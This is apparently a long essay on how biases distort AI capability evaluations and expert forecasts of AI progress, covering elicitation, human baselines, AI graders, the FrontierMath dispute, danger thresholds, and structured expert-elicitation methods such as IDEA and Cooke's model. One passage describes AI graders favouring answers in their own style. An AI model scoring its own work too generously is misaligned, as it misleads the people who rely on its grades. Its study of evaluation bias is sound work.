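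A newer design stops participants from choosing the tasks. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), everyone had eight hours to make the same program run faster, and METR randomly gave them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the later Claude Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. No one had to work without AI, so AI enthusiasts had less reason to decline to take part. But the pilot used only one task and didn't measure how much either model helps compared with no AI.

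Benchmark designers often choose tasks that a computer can mark, which may be the ones AI does best. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, instead tested six models on real work from Epoch AI. None of them, including the two that rank highest on Epoch AI's capabilities index, met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. An enthusiast could cite the index and a sceptic the work tasks, and both would be reporting real results. Evaluators could reduce the influence of either's expectations by defining a large pool of tasks and drawing from it at random.

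### How hard should evaluators try?

AI systems often do better with clearer instructions, more tools or more attempts. Evaluators call the effort to bring out what a system can do "elicitation". An evaluator who expects failure may stop after one poor result, while one who expects success keeps adjusting the instructions. If a system has a 10% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, it has a 65% chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts.

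First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research mathematics, gave ten problems to five systems in October. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved seven for $36. ProofCouncil, a system built around the same model, solved nine for $1,888. A forecaster should use the higher score to estimate what the model can do, but should probably use the lower one to estimate what a typical user will get from it.

An evaluator who sets the same budget and number of attempts for every system in advance can't try harder with a favourite. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five AI models $300 for each of 68 mathematical problems that were still open in August 2026. GPT-6 Astra solved 3% and the others solved none. But a model that fails at $300 might succeed at $3,000. Costa notes that fixed budgets can understate what systems can do and even change their ranking, so it's better to report scores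 at several budgets.

Weak elicitation matters most when developers test for dangerous abilities, because a developer that wants to release a model has a reason not to look too hard for them. If the model fails such a test, the result shows only that it didn't display the ability when testers made that much effort. Outside testers may want to look harder but lack the time. METR (2026), for example, tested Claude Opus 5.5 over ten business days.

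### Which humans count as "human level"?

When evaluators compare an AI system with people, the human side of the comparison can be just as biased as the AI side. An evaluator can make the system look superhuman by comparing it with tired volunteers, or feeble by comparing it with the world's best specialist. Costa, drawing on earlier work, recommends that evaluators state who the people were and how expert they were, give them the same tools and time as the AI, measure more than once, and record which people they excluded.

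METR's time horizons depend on how long tasks take people, so it matters which human attempts are excluded. According to a reader's notes on *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR's paper on the method, METR left out failed human attempts, estimated the length of some tasks, and had its own staff time the people doing one set. Suppose ten programmers try a task. Six finish in four hours, and four give up after eight. The successful attempts average four hours, but all ten average 5.6 hours, and that average would have been higher if the four had carried on. Leaving out the failures makes the task look shorter, so an AI that completes it gets too little credit.

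Other choices have the opposite effect. A programmer new to a project takes longer than one who has worked on it for five years, so timing newcomers makes the task look longer and the AI more impressive. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that the benchmark's design doesn't justify how much people rely on it. This objection is stronger against individual horizon lengths than against their rate of growth, which ErnestScribbler's reanalysis found to be much more robust.

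Stating the standard lets readers work out the direction of these biases, though it doesn't remove them. It also keeps evaluators from raising the standard whenever an AI system meets it.

### Blinded graders and AI graders

The surest way to keep a grader's expectations out of a score is to leave nothing to the grader's judgement. Our World in Data explains that the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath gives one point for a correct final answer and none for anything else. Adamczewski and Bloom required proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. These methods work only for tasks with answers a computer can check, so evaluators can't use them to judge whether an essay is persuasive or a proof is clear.

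When people have to judge the work, evaluators can hide who produced it. First Proof had thirty experts grade anonymised solutions for correctness, clarity and credit to earlier work. A reviewer who admired one company couldn't knowingly favour its system. Reviewers presumably still knew that machines had produced the solutions, so a general prejudice for or against AI could have affected every score. Mixing in proofs by people would reduce that risk, unless reviewers could recognise the machines' work by its style. No second group graded the same solutions with the names showing, so the results don't show how much difference the anonymity made.

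Evaluators increasingly use AI systems as graders because they can mark thousands of answers cheaply. AI graders don't have career incentives, but they can still consistently favor certain kinds of answers. Costa cites an audit in which the same answers received different scores when evaluators switched to a different AI grader. A forecaster who compares this year's scores with last year's may therefore mistake a change of grader for a change in the systems being tested.

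A model may also favour its own answers, perhaps because they have the style and mistakes it tends to produce. Removing the author's name won't prevent this if the grader responds to the style. To check for this bias, evaluators can have two models each grade their own and the other's answers, as in this invented example.

| Grader | Average score for A's answers | Average score for B's answers |
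|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80 | 70 |
| Model B | 72 | 78 |

Suppose model A rates its own answers ten points higher than model B's, while B rates its own six points higher than A's. If neither favoured itself, they should find roughly the same gap between A's answers and B's. If both favour themselves equally, the preference adds eight points to each gap, and A's answers are really two points better. But the two models may share a bias, such as favouring long answers, which this comparison can't detect. Evaluators need people to grade a sample without knowing which model wrote each answer, and should regrade old answers whenever they change the judge.

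### The dispute over FrontierMath

OpenAI announced in December 2024 that o3 had solved about a quarter of the FrontierMath problems, a score that changed many forecasts in the AI 2025 survey. OpenAI had also paid for the benchmark. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned 300 questions, owns them, and has the questions and solutions except for a set of 50 that Epoch AI would hold out. Epoch AI's contract had prevented it from disclosing this until around the time of the o3 announcement. In a reply to *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post that criticised the arrangement, Epoch AI said it had a verbal agreement that OpenAI wouldn't train models on the material. One reader told Epoch AI to get the agreement in writing and offered an even bet that OpenAI would refuse.

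OpenAI denied using the problems to guide the development of o3, and no evidence emerged in the dispute that it had. But outsiders couldn't check. The held-out set didn't exist when OpenAI announced the score, and Epoch AI's project lead said that Epoch AI couldn't vouch for the result until it had tested o3 on that set. A developer that owns the problems and has the solutions can also bias results without training on the answers, by trying many settings, keeping whichever scores best, and choosing whether to announce the score.

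Held-out questions are most useful for detecting outright memorisation. If a model had memorised many of the answers OpenAI could see, its score would fall sharply on questions whose answers OpenAI had never had. A small advantage would be much harder to detect with only 50 questions, because a model that can solve a quarter of such problems would usually score between 13% and 37%, depending on luck. More held-out questions would narrow that range, but good ones are expensive to write, which is why Epoch AI needed a wealthy funder.

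Sarma and colleagues want governments and philanthropists to pay for testing outside the leading laboratories, with held-out questions under strict access controls. Outside testers still need access to the models, and only the developers can give it. METR evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 without payment and drafted a summary, which Anthropic could review and edit before METR approved the final text.

METR later had much more access when it studied how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect information that could help its rivals, which is believable. METR could publish its main conclusions freely and tell readers about the redactions. Readers still have to take much of the evidence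 on trust, which an independent assessment is supposed to make unnecessary.

### Deciding what to report, and what counts as dangerous

Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint that AI's successes in mathematics are announced and its failures are not. They describe such successes as a numerator without a denominator. A company that announces ten solved problems may have tried twelve or a thousand. Their benchmark supplies the number of attempts by fixing the list of problems in advance and reporting every result, much as a registered plan does for an experiment.

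An organisation can also be tempted to soften a result it didn't expect. METR found that early-2025 AI tools slowed experienced programmers down, soon after it had published evidence that AI could complete tasks that take people an hour or two. It worried that readers would conclude that AI tools were useless in general (METR, 2025). Its policy is to describe results as accurately as it can at every length, from a single sentence to the full paper. Even a one-sentence summary of the slowdown therefore needs to mention experienced programmers and early 2025.

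Evaluators testing for danger also need to decide in advance what result would count as dangerous. Otherwise, once the score is known, a developer can find reasons to dismiss it as easily as a worried critic can find reasons for alarm. Sarma and colleagues suggest triggers such as AI completing several-week software projects on its own, or automating more than half of AI research.

Even a numerical threshold may not be enough, because the result can depend on how the data are analysed. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice the previous pace on well-defined tasks. But Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. If Anthropic had promised to act once progress doubled in speed, the choice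 of analysis could have decided whether it had to act. A useful threshold therefore specifies the tasks, the budget, the analysis and who makes the decision.

The threshold also has to stay in place until the test. OpenAI replaced its safety framework in 2025 while forecasters were waiting to see whether its models would reach the old danger levels. A threshold is weak protection if the developer can rewrite it. Outside testers don't always enforce one either. METR said its work on Opus 5.5 was not meant to verify compliance with any particular threshold in Anthropic's policies.

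### An audit of the data behind AI forecasts

Costa set out to forecast AI progress from public data and found that the data couldn't support the analysis he had planned. His audit, which runs to 12 August 2026, covers 62 AI systems. He needed an estimate of training computation and a time horizon from METR for each system to relate the two, but only seven systems had both. Most of the closed systems, which the public can't download, had no computation estimate. None of the 35 systems that anyone can download had a METR horizon.

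METR revised its time-horizon tasks, and seven systems have results on both versions. Costa found that if one system's horizon was twice another's on the old version, it was about 2.3 times as long on the new one. Progress that doubled the horizon every seven months on the old version would then double it about every six months on the new one. A forecaster who combined results from the two versions could mistake part of this difference for faster progress. Seven systems are too few to measure the difference precisely, and Costa estimates that reliably detecting a difference half that size would take about 31 systems.

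Of the 71 quantitative results in the audit, 52 came from METR's time-horizon work. Costa calculates that this is as concentrated as if fewer than two sources had supplied equal shares. He picked the systems for his own analysis and doesn't claim full coverage, so the proportions might differ in a fuller collection. He doesn't blame METR, whose careful records made much of the audit possible. But the 52 results share one set of tasks and one method, so they aren't independent checks. If METR's tasks suit AI better than ordinary work does, every forecast built on them will have the same bias, and more measurements from METR won't reveal it. To detect it, another group would have to test the same systems on its own tasks.

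## Do structured methods of questioning experts improve their forecasts?

Even with better tests of today's AI systems, someone still has to judge what systems will do in 2040, and organisations usually ask experts. If ten experts simply discuss the question together, the most senior or confident person may decide the result. Structured expert elicitation replaces open discussion with a fixed procedure for getting probabilities from experts and combining them. Analysts have used it to estimate quantities that nobody could measure in time, such as the danger from a volcano or how much melting ice sheets will raise sea levels.

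Structured methods of questioning experts seem to improve group forecasts. Most of the gain comes from averaging the forecasts, clearing up misread questions and giving overconfident people less influence. None of these methods measures what the experts want to happen.

### Four procedures

Suppose a government wants to know how much electricity fusion plants will supply in 2050, and recruits eight specialists.

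Under *Delphi*, which researchers at RAND developed in the 1950s, the eight experts don't need to meet. The organiser sends each of them a questionnaire, then sends everyone a summary of the group's answers and reasons, without names. The experts answer again, and the rounds continue until the answers settle. Because the answers are anonymous, nobody can defer to a famous colleague, and a professor who has written a book on why fusion will never work can change her mind privately.

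In the Sheffield method, *SHELF*, the experts first write down their judgements in private. A facilitator then shows them everyone's answers and leads a discussion, and the group tries to agree on a single distribution, which describes how likely each possible value is.

*IDEA* stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". Each expert studies the question and gives the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best estimate, and her confidence that the range contains the true value. One expert may be 60% sure of her range and another 90%, so the organiser stretches or shrinks the ranges to a common confidence level, such as 80%. The experts see and discuss one another's answers, then answer again in private. The organiser averages the second answers, so the experts don't have to agree.

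The mathematician Roger Cooke's *classical model* involves little discussion among the experts. They answer the question about fusion along with ten or more seed questions, whose answers the organiser knows or will soon know. The model gives more weight to experts who do well on the seed questions. Everyone accepts this rule before knowing whom it will favour, much as researchers register an analysis plan before they see the data.

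| Step | Problem it targets | Where organisers use it |
|---|---|---|
| Private first answer | Groupthink, deference to a dominant colleague | All four |
| Lowest and highest values as well as a best estimate | Overconfidence, fixing on the first number that comes to mind | SHELF, IDEA |
| Discussion | Misread questions, evidence that only one expert has | SHELF, IDEA |
| Private second answer | Pressure to agree | Delphi, IDEA |
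| Seed questions | Trusting reputation instead of performance | Classical model |

*Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups*, which used IDEA to predict which social science findings would replicate, gives similar reasons for asking for ranges and averaging the answers. But Hanea, Hemming and Nane (2021) point out in *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts* that many of these steps are based on good practice and intuition. They know of no experiment large enough to compare the procedures properly, and nobody has rigorously measured whether training experts about their biases helps.

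The table does not include wishful thinking. Organisers sometimes ask experts to declare conflicts of interest, but the procedures have no rule for adjusting the forecast of an expert who declares a shareholding.

### Does a second answer help?

The most detailed test of IDEA concerns the Great Barrier Reef. In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (2018), Hemming, Walshe and colleagues asked 76 people about 14 quantities that monitoring agencies would soon measure, such as the density of coral-eating starfish on one reef. They randomly assigned participants to eight groups, and 58 people completed both rounds.

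In the first round, neither years of experience nor self-rated expertise predicted accuracy, and the most accurate people weren't among those their colleagues had recommended. Men's 80% confidence ranges contained the true value about 61% of the time, and women's about 81%.

After the discussion, 44 people changed at least one best estimate. Of these, 36 became more accurate overall and eight less accurate. The typical group's 80% ranges contained the truth 69% of the time in the first round and 77% in the second. In the second round, six of the eight groups were more accurate than three-quarters of the individuals.

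The very large improvements usually came from people who had misunderstood a question. Someone who realises that a figure refers to one two-minute survey, not the whole reef, can correct a huge error without becoming less biased. Every group held a discussion, so the results don't distinguish the effect of talking from the effect of answering twice. Hemming and colleagues measured accuracy and calibration but not wishful thinking.

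The evidence on the other group procedures is thinner. Hanea and colleagues cite what they believe is the first test of SHELF's accuracy, in which three experts' group estimates were more accurate than their individual first estimates. They also say that nobody has yet collected enough evidence to show that additional Delphi-style rounds, continued until people agree or stop changing their answers, produce more reliable results.

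Experts may move towards the middle of the group's answers in later rounds simply because they have seen where it is, so their agreement is not evidence of accuracy. In several IDEA studies, though, experts tended to stay close to their first answers and moved only when they heard a good reason.

### How Cooke's model turns answers into weights

Cooke's model works with quantities, such as a price or a year. (Few people have used it for yes-or-no events, which need a different formula and many more seed questions.) For each question, an expert gives three values, called quantiles. She thinks there is a 5% chance that the truth lies below the lowest value, a 50% chance below the middle, and a 95% chance below the highest. The three values create four ranges, which should contain the truth 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time.

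Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, set out the calculation. Let *p* be the expected shares (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05) and *s* the shares that actually occurred over *M* seed questions. Then work out

*r* = 2*M* × Σ *s* ln(*s*/*p*)

where a range that never contained the truth adds nothing to the sum. If the shares match perfectly, *r* is zero. The calibration score is the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would get an *r* at least this large through bad luck, which the analyst reads from a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom.

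Suppose Ana answers ten seed questions, and the truth falls in her four ranges 1, 4, 4 and 1 times:

*r* = 20 × [2 × 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.05) + 2 × 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.45)] = 0.89

Her calibration score is 0.83, the highest possible with ten questions. Ben's counts are 3, 2, 2 and 3, so the truth fell outside his 90% ranges six times:

*r* = 20 × [2 × 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.05) + 2 × 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.45)] = 15.0

Ben's score is 0.0018. Carla's counts are 0, 1, 5 and 4. The truth was above her middle value nine times out of ten, so her estimates were too low. Her *r* is 14.7 and her score is 0.0021. Ben is overconfident and Carla is biased, but their scores are almost the same, so an analyst has to look at the counts to tell them apart.

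An expert could also score well by giving uselessly wide ranges, so the model adds an information score. It measures how far an expert concentrates her probability compared with spreading it evenly over a background range. For each question, let *b* be the shares of the background range that her four ranges take up:

information = Σ *p* ln(*p*/*b*)

The background range usually runs from the lowest to the highest value that any expert gave, plus 10% at each end. On seed questions, the analyst extends it if necessary to include the true value. For a percentage, the range can be 0 to 100. An expert who answers 30, 50 and 70 then scores 0.55, and one who answers 40, 50 and 60 scores about 1.15. The analyst averages each expert's scores over the questions, multiplies the average by the expert's calibration score, and divides by the total for all experts to get the weights. Suppose Ana's ranges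 are typically about twice as wide as Ben's and Carla's.

| Expert | Truths in the four ranges | Calibration | Information | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0.456 | 99.0% |
| Ben | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.0018 | 1.15 | 0.0021 | 0.5% |
| Carla | 0, 1, 5, 4 | 0.0021 | 1.15 | 0.0024 | 0.5% |

Calibration scores can differ between experts by factors of hundreds, and information scores usually differ by much less, so an expert's weight depends almost entirely on calibration. Analysts often also give no weight to experts who score below a cut-off, which they choose so that the combined forecast scores best on the seed questions.

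As with calibration training, an expert can get the best possible score despite wishful thinking. Suppose Ana hoped for high values on five questions and low values on the other five, and her middle value erred in the direction she hoped for every time. Her counts could still be 1, 4, 4 and 1.

The scores have other quirks. If the truth exactly equals an expert's middle value, the model counts it as falling in the range below, so someone whose middle value was exactly right on nine of ten questions would fail the calibration test, as Hemming, Hanea and colleagues (2020) note in *Weighting and aggregating expert ecological judgments*. An expert who answers 15, 17 and 75 gets about the same information score as one who answers 40, 50 and 60. Her range is three times as wide, but she has put 45% of her probability between 15 and 17. Hanea and Nane advise against reading much into the difference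 between two reasonably good calibration scores.

### Do performance weights beat equal weights?

Experts' estimates need checking. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) covers 49 professional studies in which 530 experts answered 580 seed questions from their own fields. About three-quarters of the experts had calibration scores below 0.05, the usual threshold for rejecting a hypothesis.

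Showing that performance weights improve on a simple average is harder. If analysts use the same seed questions to set the weights and to test them, the weights have an unfair advantage. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) reports that performance weights beat the simple average in 32 of 33 studies on that kind of test. For a fairer test with ten seed questions, Colson and Cooke set the weights using eight, scored the combined forecast on the other two, and repeated this for all 45 possible pairs. Performance weights beat the simple average in 26 of the 33 studies on this test, and in 42 of 49 when Cooke and colleagues extended it to more studies.

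Performance weights did better than equal weights because they produced narrower ranges, not because they were better calibrated. In the 49 studies, forecasts with performance weights had an average calibration score of 0.43 on the questions held back, compared with 0.54 for equal weights. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would average about 0.5. Colson and Cooke found that performance weights roughly doubled the information score, which corresponds to ranges about half as wide. A government choosing between two sea wall designs may value that precision, but someone who mainly fears a surprise might prefer equal weights.

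The decision analyst Robert Clemen raised the best-known objections in *Comment on Cooke's classical method* (2008). He asked whether the weights give experts a reason to report their honest beliefs on each question, and whether the advantage survives on questions other than the seed questions used to set the weights. Cooke (2008) called the second issue the most important. Clemen had tested it by removing one seed question at a time, resetting the weights and testing them on the missing question. Performance weights did better in nine of 14 studies, which could easily be luck. Lin and Cheng used the same approach on 28 studies and found a significant advantage, then on 40 studies and found none.

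Colson and Cooke reply that removing one question at a time is biased against performance weights. Suppose one expert says that a coin has an 80% chance of landing heads and another says 20%. After equal numbers of heads and tails, they have equal weight, and their combined forecast is 50%. Now remove one of the tails. The remaining tosses favour the expert who said 80%, so she gets four times as much weight, and the combined forecast becomes 68% heads. The analyst then scores this forecast on the removed toss, which was a tail. Removing a head causes the opposite error, so the forecast always favours the wrong outcome. The objection is sound, and holding back two questions ought to cause a milder version of the same problem, so the 42 wins may slightly understate the advantage of performance weights.

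But Cooke invented the model and co-wrote both of the large favourable tests, so his prior commitment to it is a possible source of bias. The data are public, so others can check the results. The reef study is also a useful check, because Hemming and colleagues had worked mostly with IDEA. They applied several versions of Cooke's weights to the eight groups and found little or no change in typical calibration. The versions that analysts normally prefer raised the information score from 1.14 to between 1.5 and 1.7. Hemming and colleagues concluded that performance weights can help, but that nobody can count on this in advance.

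Luck alone doesn't explain the differences between experts. Cooke and colleagues shuffled the answers within each panel a thousand times, creating imaginary experts whose answers were a random mix of the real experts' answers. If the differences were only luck, the real panels should have looked like the shuffled ones. In 42 of the 49 studies, the real panel's average calibration score was above the middle of the shuffled results, and other measures also showed larger differences than luck would produce. They estimate that luck could explain the differences in about a fifth of the panels.

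Identifying the right expert is harder than showing that experts differ. One study of ice sheets had 20 experts and 16 seed questions. When Cooke and colleagues weighted the experts using only 13 of the questions at a time, eight experts received some weight at least once. For seven of those eight, the weight ranged from zero to 100%, depending on which three questions were left out.

Most of the gain came from asking experts for ranges and combining them properly, which can be done without performance weights. In one of the studies, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The correct number was 200, and the average of the experts' middle values was 533. When the analysts combined the experts' full distributions and took the middle of the result, they got close to 200, with or without performance weights. Over 570 predictions, the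 typical error from averaging middle values was 1.46 times the error from combining distributions equally, and 1.65 times the error from combining them with performance weights.

Averaging the ends of experts' ranges is also a mistake. If one expert is 90% sure that a value lies between 0 and 1, and another is 90% sure that it lies between 10 and 11, averaging the ends gives a range from 5 to 6, where both experts think the value is very unlikely to be.

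### How wording changes forecasts of AI

The wording of a question can introduce an error into everyone's answers, which neither averaging nor weighting will remove. The standard example is Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey of AI researchers, in which the median dates for machines that can do every task and machines that can do every occupation were 69 years apart. Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, attributes the gap to little more than a change of one word. Others dispute that tasks and occupations are equivalent, since a respondent might think that a judge or a nurse does something no list of tasks captures. But readers could not have seen the problem if the survey had asked only one of the questions.

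Grace and colleagues also asked for forecasts in two forms. Some of the researchers they surveyed named the year by which an event would reach a given probability, and others gave the probability that it would happen by a given year. Asking about fixed years tends to produce later forecasts, although both kinds of answer are points on the same curve.

The effect can be far larger for rare events. Bouchard cites a survey, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in 2023, in which the median chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered with a percentage. When they answered in the form "1 in X" and saw examples, such as the chance of being struck by lightning, the median was 1 in 15 million, a 750,000-fold difference. Someone who wanted a frightening or a reassuring number could get it by choosing the form of the answer.

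### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025 and plans to run it until 2028. Every month it asks for forecasts and reasons from 76 computer scientists, 76 people in the AI industry, 68 economists, 119 specialists in AI policy and 60 superforecasters. About 1,400 members of the public also take part. For most of the questions, such as how much electricity AI will use, the institute will eventually be able to check who was right.

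LEAP avoids some of the problems with public predictions, because the organisers choose whom to invite and what to ask. It also allows a rough test of whether people's jobs bias their forecasts. If working in the AI industry made people much more optimistic, their forecasts should differ from those of economists. When the institute compared the four kinds of expert on questions about the pace of AI, only 32 of 408 comparisons (7.8%) showed a significant difference, not much more than the 5% expected by chance. But only 20 of the industry panellists worked for one of the five leading companies the institute named, and the comparison can't detect a bias that all four groups share.

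One of LEAP's most quoted early results rested on a confusing question. The organisers described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels and develops new cures for cancer. Nobody will be able to settle objectively which description came true, so the organisers asked experts what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match. The experts' average answer was 23% for "rapid" and 28% for "slow". The report then presented the 23% as the average expert's estimate of the chance of rapid progress, although the question had asked for a share of panellists.

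The two quantities are different, as titotal explains in a detailed critique. Suppose a panellist thinks there is a 20% chance of rapid progress. If it happens, she expects 90% of the panel to recognise it, and if it doesn't, she expects 10% to choose "rapid" anyway. The average share she should expect is

0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 10% = 26%

LEAP scores this question by squared error, so her best answer is the expected share, 26%. Under absolute error, it would be 10%, the share she thinks most likely. Neither answer matches her probability of 20%. With squared error, the expected share is guaranteed to equal her probability only if she thinks the panel will be unanimous and right. Bouchard compares the mistake of reading the share as a probability to reading a forecast that a candidate will win 55% of the vote as a 55% chance of winning the election.

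Readers of the survey can't correct for this because they don't know which question each panellist answered. The question and its scenarios filled three and a half pages, and one superforecaster later said he had misread it. A footnote in the report described yet another question, about the chance that the panel would choose each scenario. Some respondents probably mixed up these questions, since the report itself did.

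The institute accepted the criticism, and by 2 December 2025 it had changed the report to say that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose "rapid". Its researchers also defended the design, because they wanted a question they could score. One of them, Ezra Karger, argued that even someone who will call progress "rapid" whatever happens can usefully predict what his colleagues will say. This helps with prior commitments, because a professor can predict other people's votes without contradicting her book. But titotal replies that a forecast of 50% might come from someone who trusts the panel and is unsure about AI, or from someone who thinks the panel will choose at random. He suggests asking for the probability directly and adding questions about the panel that organisers can score.

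Bouchard originally objected to the choice of scenarios, and the correction doesn't settle that objection. Even in the slow scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours, and household robots can load a dishwasher in some homes. Respondents who expected less progress had no lower option, and the descriptions may have persuaded others that this much was the minimum. One of LEAP's authors replied that some panellists thought the slow scenario had already happened. METR's estimate of a 12-hour time horizon early in 2026 suggests that part of it did arrive quickly, at least on tidy tasks, but this doesn't show whether the wording influenced respondents. The organisers could test this by giving a random half of the panel a different set of scenarios, and they say they are building tests of wording into LEAP.

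### What could serve as seed questions for AI?

Cooke's weighting relies on the assumption that people who do well on the seed questions will also do well on the question that matters. That question may not be answered for decades if it concerns human-level AI, for example, and Hanea and colleagues admit that little is known about what makes a good seed question even in ordinary cases. Hanea and Nane sort seed questions by their subject and by whether the answer exists yet.

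| | Answer not yet known to anyone | Answer known to the organisers only |
|---|---|---|
| Same subject (preferred) | How long a software task will the best AI system complete next spring? | What did an unpublished test of a current system find? |
| Neighbouring subject | How many industrial robots will factories install next year? | How fast did an earlier technology become cheaper? |

Hanea and Nane prefer seed questions on the same subject as the real question, with answers that don't exist yet. They treat questions on a neighbouring subject with existing answers as a last resort. They also define "the same subject" narrowly. If the real question concerns salmonella across a country, they count seed questions about single provinces as neighbouring. By that standard, seed questions about next spring's benchmark scores are at best neighbouring when the real question is about human-level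 AI in 2050.

The answers to seed questions about AI also tend to be correlated. Cooke's calibration score treats them as independent, but one breakthrough could push ten benchmark scores above an expert's highest values at once. Her calibration score would then be below one in a trillion, even though she might have made only one mistake. An organiser could reduce this problem by mixing questions about benchmarks with questions about electricity, investment, regulation and the use of AI at work.

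Skill at one kind of judgement may not carry over to another either. Hanea and Nane mention two studies in which experts who were good at giving ranges for single quantities tended to be worse at judging how quantities depend on one another. Forecasts for 2050 rely heavily on such judgements, such as how much robotics would speed up if AI research did. In the AI 2025 survey, people with early and late timelines scored about equally well on benchmarks, so weighting their forecasts by those scores would hardly have changed the group's date for human-level machines.

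An organiser could test how well experts forecast decades ahead by using the histories of other technologies with the names removed. She might show experts the price and sales of an unnamed product over its first 15 years and ask for a range for its price 20 years later. Experts who recognised the product would spoil the test, so she would have to disguise the figures or use obscure products. Her own expectations could also bias her choice of cases, since someone who believes in fast progress will think first of technologies that succeeded. She could instead draw the cases at random from a list that includes failures.

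## What happens when people with opposed views forecast together?

When experts disagree, most structured methods average their answers. In an adversarial collaboration, the opponents examine their disagreement instead. They agree in advance on the question, what evidence would bear on it, and which results would count against each side. The Forecasting Research Institute has tried something like this twice with forecasts of the danger from AI, and both times the two sides' forecasts hardly got closer.

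### Agreeing on what would count

Suppose one engineer gives an 80% chance that a fusion plant will sell electricity by 2040, and another gives 5%. Each describes the other's view until the other agrees that the description is accurate. They then look for something they can both observe soon, such as whether a new magnet survives a year of use, and each writes down what they would forecast if it does and if it doesn't. A neutral moderator often makes sure they follow through.

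Forecasting with an opponent might expose commitments that training and scoring miss. Calibration training only corrects errors on questions with known answers, and scoring has to wait for the outcome. An opponent can attack an assumption before then, and has a motive to find a weak one. Peirce said that writing down a question doesn't produce real doubt, but a well-informed opponent might produce it. If a forecaster can't name any test result that would change her mind, either the proposed tests are irrelevant or she is committed to her answer.

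Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025), in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, questioned 29 scholars from 13 adversarial collaborations. One team had discovered that its disagreement with an existing model came partly from its own choice of analysis. About a third of the scholars said that they or their opponents had changed their minds, about a quarter said that nobody had, and the rest gave more complicated answers. One said that people don't change their minds much but "just open them a little wider". The overall record of these collaborations is probably worse than the answers suggest, because nobody who had abandoned one replied.

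Sometimes neither side wins. In *An Adversarial Collaboration on the Rigidity-of-the-Right, Rigidity-of-Extremes, or Symmetry*, Bowes and colleagues (2025) ran two pre-registered studies with 6,181 participants to test which political views make people slowest to follow evidence. They found that "The Answer Depends on the Question", as the paper's subtitle puts it.

Opponents may also settle for a test that hardly matters. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, which comes from a collaboration between proponents of rival theories, warns that looking for experiments about which every theory makes a prediction can lead to compromises on peripheral points. Forecasters who disagree about 2100 have the same problem, because a question they can settle by 2030 may have little to do with why they disagree.

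### Paying people to persuade each other

From June to October 2022, 169 superforecasters and experts took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which covered threats such as AI, nuclear war and engineered diseases. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a four-stage process meant to reward accurate forecasts and reasons that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Participants forecast alone, then in separate teams of superforecasters and experts, then in mixed teams, and finally after seeing another team's arguments.

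The organisers could not yet reward people for being right about 2100, so they offered bonuses to participants who wrote persuasive reasons and accurately predicted what others would forecast. This gave participants a good incentive to understand their opponents, but a sceptic could predict exactly how worried the experts would be without becoming more worried.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that few participants changed their minds, even among the most active. The median AI expert gave AI a 3% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave it 0.38%.

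Some participants blamed the format. One, quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, thought participants had spread their persuasion too thinly across the 59 questions, and wished he had concentrated on a few central disagreements. Another, replying to the institute's announcement, recalled that feedback often took more than a week, by which time he had forgotten his own reasoning. He knew most of his teammates only by username. A reader pointed out that 51% of the experts had dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

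### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried experts

The institute's next project, in April and May 2023, gave people more time and far fewer questions. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 22 people because they disagreed about AI risk. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1%. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the field.

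The participants forecast whether AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100. This meant either human extinction or a collapse that kept the population below one million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years.

The sceptics read the main arguments for worrying, and most attended question sessions with specialists in AI risk. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with an opponent, usually with a moderator. The two summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes, which are near-term questions whose answers would change their forecasts for 2100. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

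The sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The debate caused little of this small change. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, but three of them attributed this to how governments and the public were reacting to AI after OpenAI released GPT-4.

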